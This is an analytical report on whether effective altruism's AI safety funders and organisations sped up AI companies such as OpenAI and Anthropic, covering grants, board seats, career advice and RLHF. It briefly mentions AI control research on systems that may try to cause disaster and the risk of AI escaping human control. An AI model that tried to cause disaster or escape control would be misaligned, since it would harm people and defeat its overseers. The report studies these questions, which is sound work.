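# Do effective altruism's AI safety institutions do more harm than good, and should they be reformed or closed?

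## Which institutions are accused, and of what?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of organisations that try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with the money and time available. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford. Its early advice was about poverty, and encouraged people to find the charities that save the most lives per dollar and give them much more than people usually give. Some of its philosophers soon applied the same reasoning to people not yet born. They argued that if a catastrophe could cut off a future containing vast numbers of lives, making that catastrophe slightly less likely might be worth more than any relief effort today. This view is called longtermism, and its supporters came to worry most about advanced AI.

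The worry about AI came from outside effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, had argued since the early 2000s that a machine far more capable than people could pursue goals fatal to them. In 2009 he started LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose regulars became known as rationalists. Effective altruists read it, rationalists gave to EA charities, and by the middle of the 2010s the two groups overlapped heavily in the San Francisco Bay Area, though many people in one group wanted no part in the other. The funders, career advisers, community bodies and research groups tied to EA or LessWrong that work on AI risk grew out of this overlap. This report calls them "the ecosystem".

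### The bodies and their present state

Most of the money has come from a couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, finds and recommends grants for their foundation, Good Ventures. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that the couple had given over $4 billion with its help and that it had supported AI safety since 2015. AI is one of more than a dozen causes it works on.

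The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly gives out money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several recommenders rank the applications separately, and the donor decides how much weight each recommender gets. In its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the fund expected to give out $10 million to $20 million in its largest track, with six recommenders.

A third funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, made small, early, speculative grants, often to individuals. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each, according to EA Funds, the donation platform that houses it. In 2026 its managers decided to close it. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives their reasons: other funders had moved into the field, the managers had work they thought more valuable, and their more unusual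 grants created legal trouble for the parent charity. They also did not want to hand the fund's name to strangers, because they thought donors had trusted them personally. About $2.8 million of the balance goes to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million seeds a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* confirms the closure and reports that a comparable fund at Longview Philanthropy, another EA-linked adviser to donors, is also closing.

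Two organisations mainly advise or organise people. 80,000 Hours gives career advice through a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it had become independent of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that once housed much of the movement. It said in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly able as a person, and do little or no research into careers outside AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences, supports its local groups and hosts its main forum. EA Funds rejoined CEA in mid-2025. In *Building sustainable momentum*, its report on that year, CEA set a target of 10–15% growth for 2026 and admitted that its own exit from Effective Ventures had taken longer than planned.

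Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and a conference site in Berkeley. In 2026 it opened a platform where several donors choose from one pool of applications. The announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, gave $15 million to $25 million as the expected size of the first round.

The research groups are smaller and quite different from one another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, spent years on the mathematics of idealised reasoners and now mostly campaigns for governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Redwood Research works on "AI control", meaning ways to use an AI system without disaster even if it is trying to cause one. METR measures what the most capable models can do unaided, chiefly by the length of the tasks they can finish.

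Frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few rivals) build and sell the most capable AI systems, and none of the bodies above is one of them. Some of these bodies have funded such a company (Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017), advised one or supplied it with staff, and people have moved between the bodies and the companies for a decade. Still, a complaint about OpenAI's conduct counts against an EA institution only to the extent that the institution's money, advice or people affected that conduct.

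Insiders disagree about whether the ecosystem is a single thing. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, has argued that Lightcone and MIRI share no power base with the Open Philanthropy circle, noting that Lightcone could not receive Open Philanthropy money. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI and is now one of the ecosystem's most detailed critics, replied that this sounds like an Episcopalian insisting to a non-Christian that he has nothing to do with the Baptists. He proposed looking at how fiercely the factions fight and how many policies they end up backing together. By those tests, "ecosystem" is a reasonably accurate term. The divisions between funders also shift. *Lightcone Commons*' tentative list of donors for its first round includes Moskovitz, at about $5 million, alongside Tallinn. But a charge that is true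 of Open Philanthropy may not be true of MIRI, and critics who write "EA" when they mean one grant-maker make their claims harder to check.

### The plan they started from

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities are what a system can do, whether or not it does what people want. A chess engine that plays better has gained only capability. A chatbot that starts following instructions is harder to classify, because it is both closer to what its users intend and a far more useful product.

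The plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. The difference between the two speeds matters more than either speed alone, as some invented figures show. Suppose a working alignment method is twenty years away and dangerously powerful AI is fifteen years away, so the method would arrive five years late. If research brings the method eight years closer and the AI one year closer, the method arrives two years before the AI. If research instead brings the method one year closer and the AI four years closer, the method arrives eight years late, even though every paper from that research could legitimately count as progress on alignment. A capability side effect is an increase in capabilities or investment that results from safety work in this way.

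Later accounts overstate how clear it is who held the plan. In *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the field, Ngo doubts that it ever guided MIRI much. He cites Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, who in 2015 described its research as a search for the parts of the problem that would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. On Ngo's account, the comparison of speeds began as a background consideration and became important only when EA habits of thought arrived, because effective altruists wanted to justify each line of research by its consequences. This matters for any accusation of betrayal, because the standard an institution failed may be one that outsiders or latecomers attached to it rather than one it announced.

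The plan also left the ecosystem's attitude to the companies unsettled. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* raises the question of whether people in AI safety should have treated AI companies more as environmentalists treat oil companies. People at the companies may see building AI and aligning it as complementary, much as an aircraft maker wants planes that fly and don't crash. But many people in AI safety believed that nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligent system and that the best hope was delay. To them, working on more powerful AI looked like the opposite of the plan, yet they stayed on friendly terms with the people doing it.

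### Three charges

The best-known accusation is that the ecosystem's money, staff and ideas brought dangerous AI closer. To prove it, a critic has to show three things: that something passed from an institution to the companies, such as a grant, a group of researchers or a training method; that the companies moved faster because of it; and that earlier arrival is worse than later arrival. Archives, emails and interviews can settle the first claim, and sometimes have. They can't settle the second, which depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The third is a judgement about AI itself, and someone who expects the technology to go well could accept the first two claims and conclude that the institutions did good by speeding it up.

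Other critics accuse the ecosystem of obstruction, saying it slows useful technology or pushes it in the wrong direction. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of posts on EA's own forum, rejects the argument that campaigning now will nudge regulation up towards the right level. Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, expects society to respond strongly to AI without any help from effective altruists. He also thinks societies regulate most technologies too heavily, and has trouble naming one that they clearly regulate too little. If he is right on both counts, more campaigning would push regulation past the right level. Testing this requires evidence about how governments would have treated AI without the campaigners, how far particular rules prevent new medicines or cheaper services, and how large the danger is. Who paid for OpenAI has little bearing on it. Barnett's appeal to past technologies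 also depends on AI resembling them, which his opponents deny.

An institution can consistently be accused of both acceleration and obstruction, because it can speed AI up in one place and slow it down in another. A funder might help one frontier company grow while its grantees lobby for rules that keep a hospital from using a harmless diagnostic tool. In a talk at an EA conference, Ngo named massive acceleration among the harms AI safety might cause, along with legislation that adds bureaucracy and rules that get in the way of safety techniques. But a critic can't consistently count a month of delay at a company as one harm and the absence of that same delay as another.

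Another charge is that the ecosystem's habits of judgement make it too untrustworthy to hold power. Ngo's case rests on this charge. In *What just happened?* he says he is not confident that faster AI has been bad for the world, because establishing that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences, which he does not think he can do reliably. He is confident, however, that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls pessimization, cannot safely hold great power, and that neither can a community that fails to hold them to account. The relevant evidence is what leaders said they would do, what followed, whether anyone objected at the time, and whether the leaders changed course. He thinks the pattern continues. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo, quotes his list of current mistakes, which includes trusting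 Anthropic too much, as the field once trusted OpenAI, and doing alignment research that closely resembles research to maximise capabilities.

The charge that these institutions cannot be trusted is easier to examine than the charge that they have done net harm, because it depends on their track record and not on what would have happened without them. But a group can reason badly and do good by luck, or reason well and fail because of much larger forces. A poor record is therefore a reason for donors to stop trusting a group, though it does not show whether the group has made the world worse.

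### What "net-harmful" means

An institution is net-harmful if, even counting its benefits, it leaves the world worse than it would have been without the institution. Nobody can observe that alternative world, which is called the counterfactual.

People on both sides tend to forget two consequences of the definition. First, showing that an institution caused harm does not show that it did more harm than good, because it may also have prevented a larger harm. For example, a research group whose work sped up a company by three months might also have developed the test that stops a disaster. Second, the size of a harm depends on what others would have done in the institution's place. If another donor would have made the same grant six months later, the first donor's contribution is roughly six months of whatever the grant bought, however important the recipient later became. The same discount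 applies to the good the institution claims, so a funder that answers critics by saying its grants were replaceable cannot also claim full credit for what those grants achieved.

Ngo argues that when two groups each help to do something bad, and either alone would have been enough, both are responsible even though removing one would have changed nothing. This seems ethically right, and it means a person can conclude both that an institution behaved badly and that closing it ten years ago would have made no difference.

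### Malaria nets

Much of what effective altruists pay for has nothing to do with AI. Coefficient Giving credits its global health grants with saving over 100,000 lives, and it supported late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine. Malaria nets are the familiar example of EA charity, largely because GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends them. GiveWell (2017), on a page it has since updated, explains that Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017, and that the two organisations now have separate staff, money and governing bodies. A finding that AI grants did harm would therefore have no bearing on whether malaria nets work, and ending those grants would not require anyone to stop buying nets.

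Habryka complains that defenders run the argument the other way. Critics object to EA's effect on AI, he says, and hear in reply that surely they can't be against bednets. He regards this as a motte and bailey, a manoeuvre in which someone advances a contestable claim and, under attack, retreats to one that nobody disputes. He also thinks the charitable and AI sides have mostly the same leaders, and that effects on technology and the long-term future are so large that the rest hardly alters the total. (He would rather see EA reformed than shut, but thinks reform unlikely.)

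Simple arithmetic explains why he holds that last view. About eight billion people are alive, so raising the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 80,000 has the same expected toll as 100,000 deaths. For anyone who takes extinction from AI seriously, the lives saved by the nets therefore cannot outweigh even a tiny increase in that risk. But a tiny reduction in the risk would also far outweigh the nets, so the lives they save don't help settle whether the AI safety work does more harm than good.

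Habryka's claim about shared leadership is less accurate than it was. Another participant in the same exchange replied that it was becoming less true as Effective Ventures spun off its projects, though they still largely shared funding. Effective Ventures had announced that plan in *EV updates* after settling with the estate of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors. 80,000 Hours has since left Effective Ventures. Funding has separated much less. EA Funds reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, citing the growth it expects in giving from Good Ventures. That foundation also funds Coefficient Giving's AI grants. EA Funds itself runs a global health fund and an animal welfare fund alongside its AI grant-making.

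So Habryka is right that malaria nets don't answer criticism of the AI work, and whether a particular defender uses them that way has to be judged case by case. Coefficient Giving's list of achievements puts malaria and AI safety a few lines apart, as one would expect of any funder with a dozen causes. Closure raises a practical difficulty. Ending an AI programme would leave GiveWell intact, but abandoning the shared name, conferences and donor network would affect people who have never given a dollar to AI safety.

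## Did their money and people help build the leading AI companies?

The ecosystem's institutions supplied the AI companies with money, people, and a good reputation among those who worried about safety. The money is easiest to trace because grants and investments leave records, but the people probably mattered more.

### DeepMind and the people who warned about AI

The connection is older than EA's money. Yudkowsky's institute, later renamed MIRI, ran a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit, and the investor Peter Thiel was one of its main donors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two researchers who wanted to build general AI, spoke there in the summer of 2010. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Thiel's firm invested in DeepMind, which Hassabis and Legg started in London with Mustafa Suleyman. Tallinn, who had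 come to see AI as dangerous through Yudkowsky's writing, also invested. Google bought the company in 2014.

The same warnings helped bring about OpenAI, DeepMind's rival. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Ben Hoffman retells how Hassabis visited Elon Musk's rocket factory. Musk said that a colony on Mars would give people somewhere to flee if AI went wrong, and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow them there. Musk had also heard the arguments of Yudkowsky and of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2015 he, Sam Altman and several others started OpenAI as a non-profit. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, but he helped make that decision and knows better than most what influenced it.

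No EA grant-maker had a part in any of this, and closing one would not have prevented it. The founders had encountered the idea that machines far more capable than people were possible and might come within their lifetimes. Someone who believes that can decide to prevent such machines or to build them before somebody worse does.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the work on safety and governance.

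Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) gives the reasons for the grant. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and much less from the money, since OpenAI had other backers. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and governments that were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. Such an organisation could employ safety researchers and make their worries respectable. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, study of future policy problems and good basic research.

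Open Philanthropy correctly forecast that OpenAI would be important. But in its published reasoning, it did not discuss whether OpenAI, with its help, might make dangerous AI arrive sooner. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good even without the partnership. It planned to ask after three years whether OpenAI had become a positive force, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was pushing the company in that direction.

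Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on its technical advisers when it singled out OpenAI and DeepMind, so at least two of the people it could consult about OpenAI's merits worked there. Disclosing this was honest and let outsiders discount Open Philanthropy's judgement, but it did not make that judgement more independent.

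### Was the seat cheap?

Some observers thought Open Philanthropy had got its OpenAI board seat at a bargain, because its $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders and backers had pledged. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argues that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, then OpenAI was getting something else for the seat, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant exceeded all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He worried less about people who already followed the subject than about newcomers a year later, who would see the EA movement's default funder backing OpenAI alongside MIRI, hear no criticism from either, and assume there was a consensus.

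His other complaint was about OpenAI itself. He thought DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could stop to check its work if it came close to something dangerous. With a credible rival, each company might skip precautions for fear that the other would finish first, and OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would help still more rivals catch up. Hoffman said he had found nobody in the AI risk community willing to defend the original plan for OpenAI as their own view.

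Commenters on both essays made reasonable objections. One asked for evidence that OpenAI, which had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, needed anyone's endorsement. Another pointed out that donors had pledged the billion dollars but might not have paid it, so $30 million could be a large share of OpenAI's cash. Hoffman replied that either the grant substantially enlarged an organisation that he thought was raising the risk, or it did not, and OpenAI was giving up a board seat for something other than money. On the question of a race, several commenters observed that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had AI laboratories before OpenAI existed. One of them, Andrew Schreiber, argued that DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had done far more to alert governments and scientists in Asia to AI. On the evidence available in 2017, the commenters had the stronger argument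 about the race, but it looks weaker now that OpenAI's ChatGPT has set off the commercial race.

Moskovitz later gave the fullest defence from the donor's side on EA's forum, after rereading messages from 2016 and discussing the matter with Karnofsky. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. Most likely, he thought, either OpenAI would have run short of money sooner, and so done its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier, or its first backers would have given more. He hoped the grant had even slowed things down. He remembered Altman's approach as more a friendly invitation to join in than a sales pitch.

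Moskovitz's opponent in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, the forum thread where much of this argument took place, thought the extra money might have kept OpenAI going until it had something impressive enough to win Microsoft's first $1 billion. The opponent compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance of a winner each time. On those invented figures, $30 million alone gives a 26% chance of at least one winner. Adding it to a laboratory's existing $100 million raises the chance from 63% to 73%, while adding it to $1 billion makes almost no difference because the laboratory is already nearly certain to win. Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. As a board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had seen investors fund a good story and modest milestones, so he thought OpenAI could have raised a smaller sum on less impressive results.

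The grant's importance depends on how much of the $1 billion OpenAI actually received. In 2024, in its dispute with Musk, OpenAI said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. That total is much closer to $100 million than to $1 billion, and the $30 million grant made up over a fifth of it. The grant therefore seems to have been a significant sum for OpenAI, contrary to what both Hoffman and the people he was attacking claimed. Moskovitz may still be right that investors would have provided the money otherwise.

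It is harder to establish what Open Philanthropy got for the money. Moskovitz said he couldn't share much for legal reasons, but that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Defenders of the grant could point to a more concrete benefit in July 2023, when OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. One defender wrote that the grant had now paid for itself. Another person in the discussion noted that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 supply would be less than a tenth of one per cent of its 2027 supply. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024.

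### November 2023

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive.

Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counted three people with deep ties to effective altruism on OpenAI's six-member board: Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. That is fair for Toner, who directed strategy at a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, and for McCauley, who sat on the board of Effective Ventures. D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and was a director of Moskovitz's software company, which ties him more to a donor than to the movement. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted with the three. Two months before the vote,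 OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists.

Toner later explained that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for whatever worried the board, but that after some years the four directors concluded they could not believe what he told them (Fortune, 2024). The conflict reached a crisis after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its competitor Anthropic.

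The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but little other power. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company. By Tuesday night he was on his way back and most of the board was gone, *Wired* reported in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. He later regained his board seat, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) record in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, their study of AI start-ups.

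This is strong evidence against the 2017 plan, which assumed that a director could steer the company. OpenAI's value lay in its researchers and Microsoft's computers, but the researchers could leave, and Microsoft could hire them. Defenders reply that the outcome was not inevitable. Prediction markets gave Altman a real chance of staying out, and one defender argued that if he had, nobody would now call the board's influence underwhelming. The directors may also have handled it badly, since they gave the public and the staff very little explanation. But if one mismanaged weekend could destroy the board's control, that control was never worth very much. The directors acted over Altman's honesty, so the episode is weak evidence about whether they could have stopped a dangerous model, when the staff might have been easier or much harder to persuade.

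While the outcome was still uncertain, Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile voluntary, EA-inspired governance schemes were, and that "the world should not rely on such governance working as intended." His words support the view that good people on a board are no substitute for rules that bind the company from outside. Semafor presented them more broadly, as doubt about running companies on EA principles at all. Even the narrower view carried weight coming from Tallinn, because he had invested in another company that relied on a voluntary scheme.

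### Anthropic

Around the end of 2020 a group of researchers and managers left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic as a company that would put safety first. Dario Amodei became its chief executive and Daniela Amodei its president. Anthropic had several links to effective altruism. The Amodeis had shared a house with Karnofsky, who went to work at the company in 2025. The first five trustees of the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors included Christiano and Zach Robinson, who then ran the American arm of Effective Ventures. The company has distanced itself from the effective altruism label. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with it and thought the term a little outdated.

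EA-linked money was far more important at Anthropic than it had been at OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of that came from his cryptocurrency businesses, which collapsed in fraud seven months later. Unlike Open Philanthropy's grant, these were investments from which the investors stood to profit.

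| EA-linked money | Set beside | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI | $1 billion pledged to OpenAI in 2015 | 3% |
| The same | About $135 million actually donated | 22% |
| One year's $10 million | OpenAI's spending in 2017, about $32 million | 32% |
| The full $30 million | Microsoft's investment by late 2023, $13 billion | 0.2% |
| Bankman-Fried's $500 million in Anthropic | Anthropic's first two rounds, $704 million | 71% |
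| The same | Amazon's commitment to Anthropic by late 2024, $8 billion | 6% |

The figure for OpenAI's spending is an estimate based on its cloud-computing bill of $7.9 million, which was about a quarter of the total. All these sums are small compared with what the companies raised later, but some are large compared with what they had at the time. The best reason to think early money matters more than its size suggests is that a young company that runs out of money never reaches its later funding rounds.

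The companies might have survived without this money. Anthropic's founders included several of the people who had built GPT-3, then the most impressive language model in the world, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, joined the first round. Ordinary investors would very likely have backed them, perhaps with less money or on harder terms. The half a billion dollars in the spring of 2022 would have been harder to replace, because Anthropic had no product on sale and most investors had not yet seen a reason to spend on that scale. I would put more weight on that sum than on the $30 million, though without it Anthropic seems more likely to have been delayed by some months than never to have existed.

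The effect of Open Philanthropy's approval is harder to measure than the effect of its money. In 2017, commenters reasonably asked for evidence that OpenAI needed that approval, and the best evidence since then concerns recruits. In 2023, an insider who thought the grant was a good idea wrote on EA's forum that its main drawback was the implied endorsement, which might have encouraged effective altruists to work at OpenAI. His estimate, which is only one person's guess, was that people with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, and that the money had a tiny effect by comparison. He also thought that most of them would have gone to OpenAI without the grant.

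### The case against Anthropic's leaders

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen, who organises training programmes for AI safety researchers, made the most detailed argument about the role of effective altruism's people. He contends that Anthropic's leaders were in effect "moderate accelerationists" who made choices that sped up AI and gave flawed safety reasons for them. Most of his evidence concerns their years at OpenAI and comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book about the company.

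According to Hao, Dario Amodei wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss their values with, so that his team could test RLHF on something better than a toy problem. His safety researchers therefore joined Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT model, and trained larger ones. In April 2019, a demonstration of an improved GPT-2 softened Bill Gates's opposition to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Microsoft then supplied a machine with ten thousand specialised chips, when a project using a few dozen was considered large. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3, though some colleagues preferred to scale up in smaller steps. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold back release, and use the lead to make the model safe.

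Ellen adds that the group published what it learned. In January 2020 it released a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its size, training data and computing power increase. Most of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote it. The GPT-3 paper followed later that year. Researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook noticed and asked for more resources, though most of their executives held back until ChatGPT came out. Ellen asks why the group showed competitors how to make progress if it wanted to gain time for safety work. He rejects the defence that somebody else would soon have done the same, and guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

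Ellen concedes that the essay isn't balanced, and that Sutskever and others outside the AI safety community led much of the scaling. A critic who debated him online conceded that GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI progress with no direct safety benefit. But the critic thought that letting people who did not care about the risk lead AI development would be worse than losing some time, and that practical alignment work needs capable models and people inside the companies who want to do it. Ellen doubts that such work can ever succeed, so he sees no benefit that would make up for the lost time. The two agreed that their real disagreement was over whether practical alignment work can succeed.

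Ellen's case is strong on what Amodei's group did. These people trained the models themselves, so the case doesn't depend on tracing a chain of grants and influence. It is less clear how much responsibility EA institutions bear for their work. Amodei had worked at Baidu and Google before OpenAI, and would surely have been an AI researcher without effective altruism. The EA ecosystem gave his group friends, advice, moral support and, when the group left OpenAI, money. Ellen's estimate of a few years is a guess about what Google and others would have done, and should be assessed separately.

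### Advice to take jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours has steered people towards the companies more deliberately than any funder has. For years its job board listed jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic, including some only loosely related to safety. It reasoned that these jobs teach useful skills, that less careful people would otherwise take them, and that safety teams need colleagues who share their concerns.

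Around 2022 a member of EA's forum complained about meeting capabilities researchers and AI salespeople at EA events, and asked why a movement that considered such work very dangerous treated it as normal. Some answered that gaining one safety researcher would justify tolerating several capabilities researchers. Others said that shunning people would drive them away from safety. Nobody in the discussion could say how many people who took capabilities jobs "to build skills" later moved to safety work, though the argument for those jobs depends on that number. When asked for an update four years later, one of the complainer's opponents replied that the complaint had been much closer to the truth, and that both sides should have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research.

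80,000 Hours restricted which OpenAI jobs it listed in 2024, after several safety researchers left the company and a LessWrong moderator asked 80,000 Hours to drop OpenAI from its job board. A staff member replied that the organization had lost confidence in OpenAI and now listed only jobs there in information security or direct safety work. He added that a listing did not endorse the employer. A year later, Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours still recommended Anthropic to talented engineers.

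The narrower rule is easier to defend, since a security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model does not obviously speed up its development. By adopting it, 80,000 Hours also in effect admitted that its earlier listings went too far. But the disclaimer about endorsement has the problem Hoffman described in 2017. A young graduate who trusts 80,000 Hours to find jobs that do good will take a listing as a recommendation despite the disclaimer. And although one engineer makes little difference to a company's speed, as Ellen's opponent observed, an adviser that steers people for a decade is responsible for their combined effect.

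### From research into business

Some people have left EA-funded organisations to start new AI businesses. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and had Open Philanthropy as a major funder, to start Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents can practise office and programming tasks, and its declared aim is to automate all human work. Barnett is also the critic who thinks EA campaigners are likely to push regulation too far, so his choice wasn't hypocritical. But the episode was awkward for donors who had funded Epoch's research in the hope of making AI safer, because they had helped to train and make the reputations of people who then set out to speed AI up.

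Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable fund and then on OpenAI's alignment team, until OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting AGI within a few years. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the middle of 2025. The fund's direct effect on the speed of AI is probably smaller than that figure suggests, because a company receives nothing when a fund buys its listed shares from another investor, although a higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. The essay may have had a larger effect, because it urged readers in government and finance to treat AGI as a race that the United States had to win.

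These cases show that people can use knowledge and contacts from the ecosystem to build AI or profit from it, and that they can change their minds about what they want to do. There are too few cases to show how common such moves are.

### Christiano joins the board

The strategy of influencing AI companies from inside continued after the defeat of 2023. On 9 September 2026 Christiano, one of the two advisers whose ties Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017, announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says there is a meaningful risk that rapidly accelerating AI will very soon and irreversibly escape human control. He does not believe that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He is joining because he thinks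 OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

His position is stronger in some ways than Karnofsky's was in 2017, when Karnofsky had only a board seat and his ability to persuade. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA en su junta directiva*, an Argentine report that draws on TechCrunch. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained twenty concessions before they let OpenAI restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, considers the most important to be a requirement that the company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions.

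Researchers can still threaten to leave, so the weakness that the crisis exposed remains. The foundation's board is also not very separate from the business it supervises. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

Christiano says that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, which answers Hoffman's old objection as directly as a statement can. In the LessWrong comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one critic wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had previously led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity" ways. He thought the reasonable response was to break with Constellation, a Berkeley centre for AI safety researchers whose strategy he believed Christiano had shaped more than anyone. Another reader doubted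 that Christiano still had that much influence, since he had largely stopped posting around the time he went to work for the US government.

Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board shows that a leading alignment researcher still thinks a board seat is worth having, even at a company he considers unprepared. It is not yet evidence that having him there makes the company safer. Christiano seems to accept this, because he asks outsiders to judge OpenAI and its competitors by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and a respected critic's presence on the board does not count as either.

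## Did alignment research make AI more capable?

Christiano joined OpenAI's staff nine years before he joined its board, and worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. He and his colleagues hoped it would be a first step towards controlling machines more capable than their makers. In November 2022 RLHF helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, and the commercial race began. Because RLHF came out of alignment research, it is the best case for testing whether the research itself, and not just the money and staff around it, had the side effects that the ecosystem's plan was meant to avoid.

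### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model such as GPT-3 to predict what comes next on web pages, so it may treat an instruction as the first item in a list of instructions. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. GPT-3 could write stories, but it had no particular tendency to do what the user wanted.

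*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts from customers and the contractors. Many companies would have tried this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, without any interest in alignment.

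Next, the contractors compared answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the models produced several answers and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to compare, and ranking nine gives 36. The team used these comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any answer a number. The gap between two numbers stands for the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

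P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A one-point gap makes it 73%, and a two-point gap makes it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

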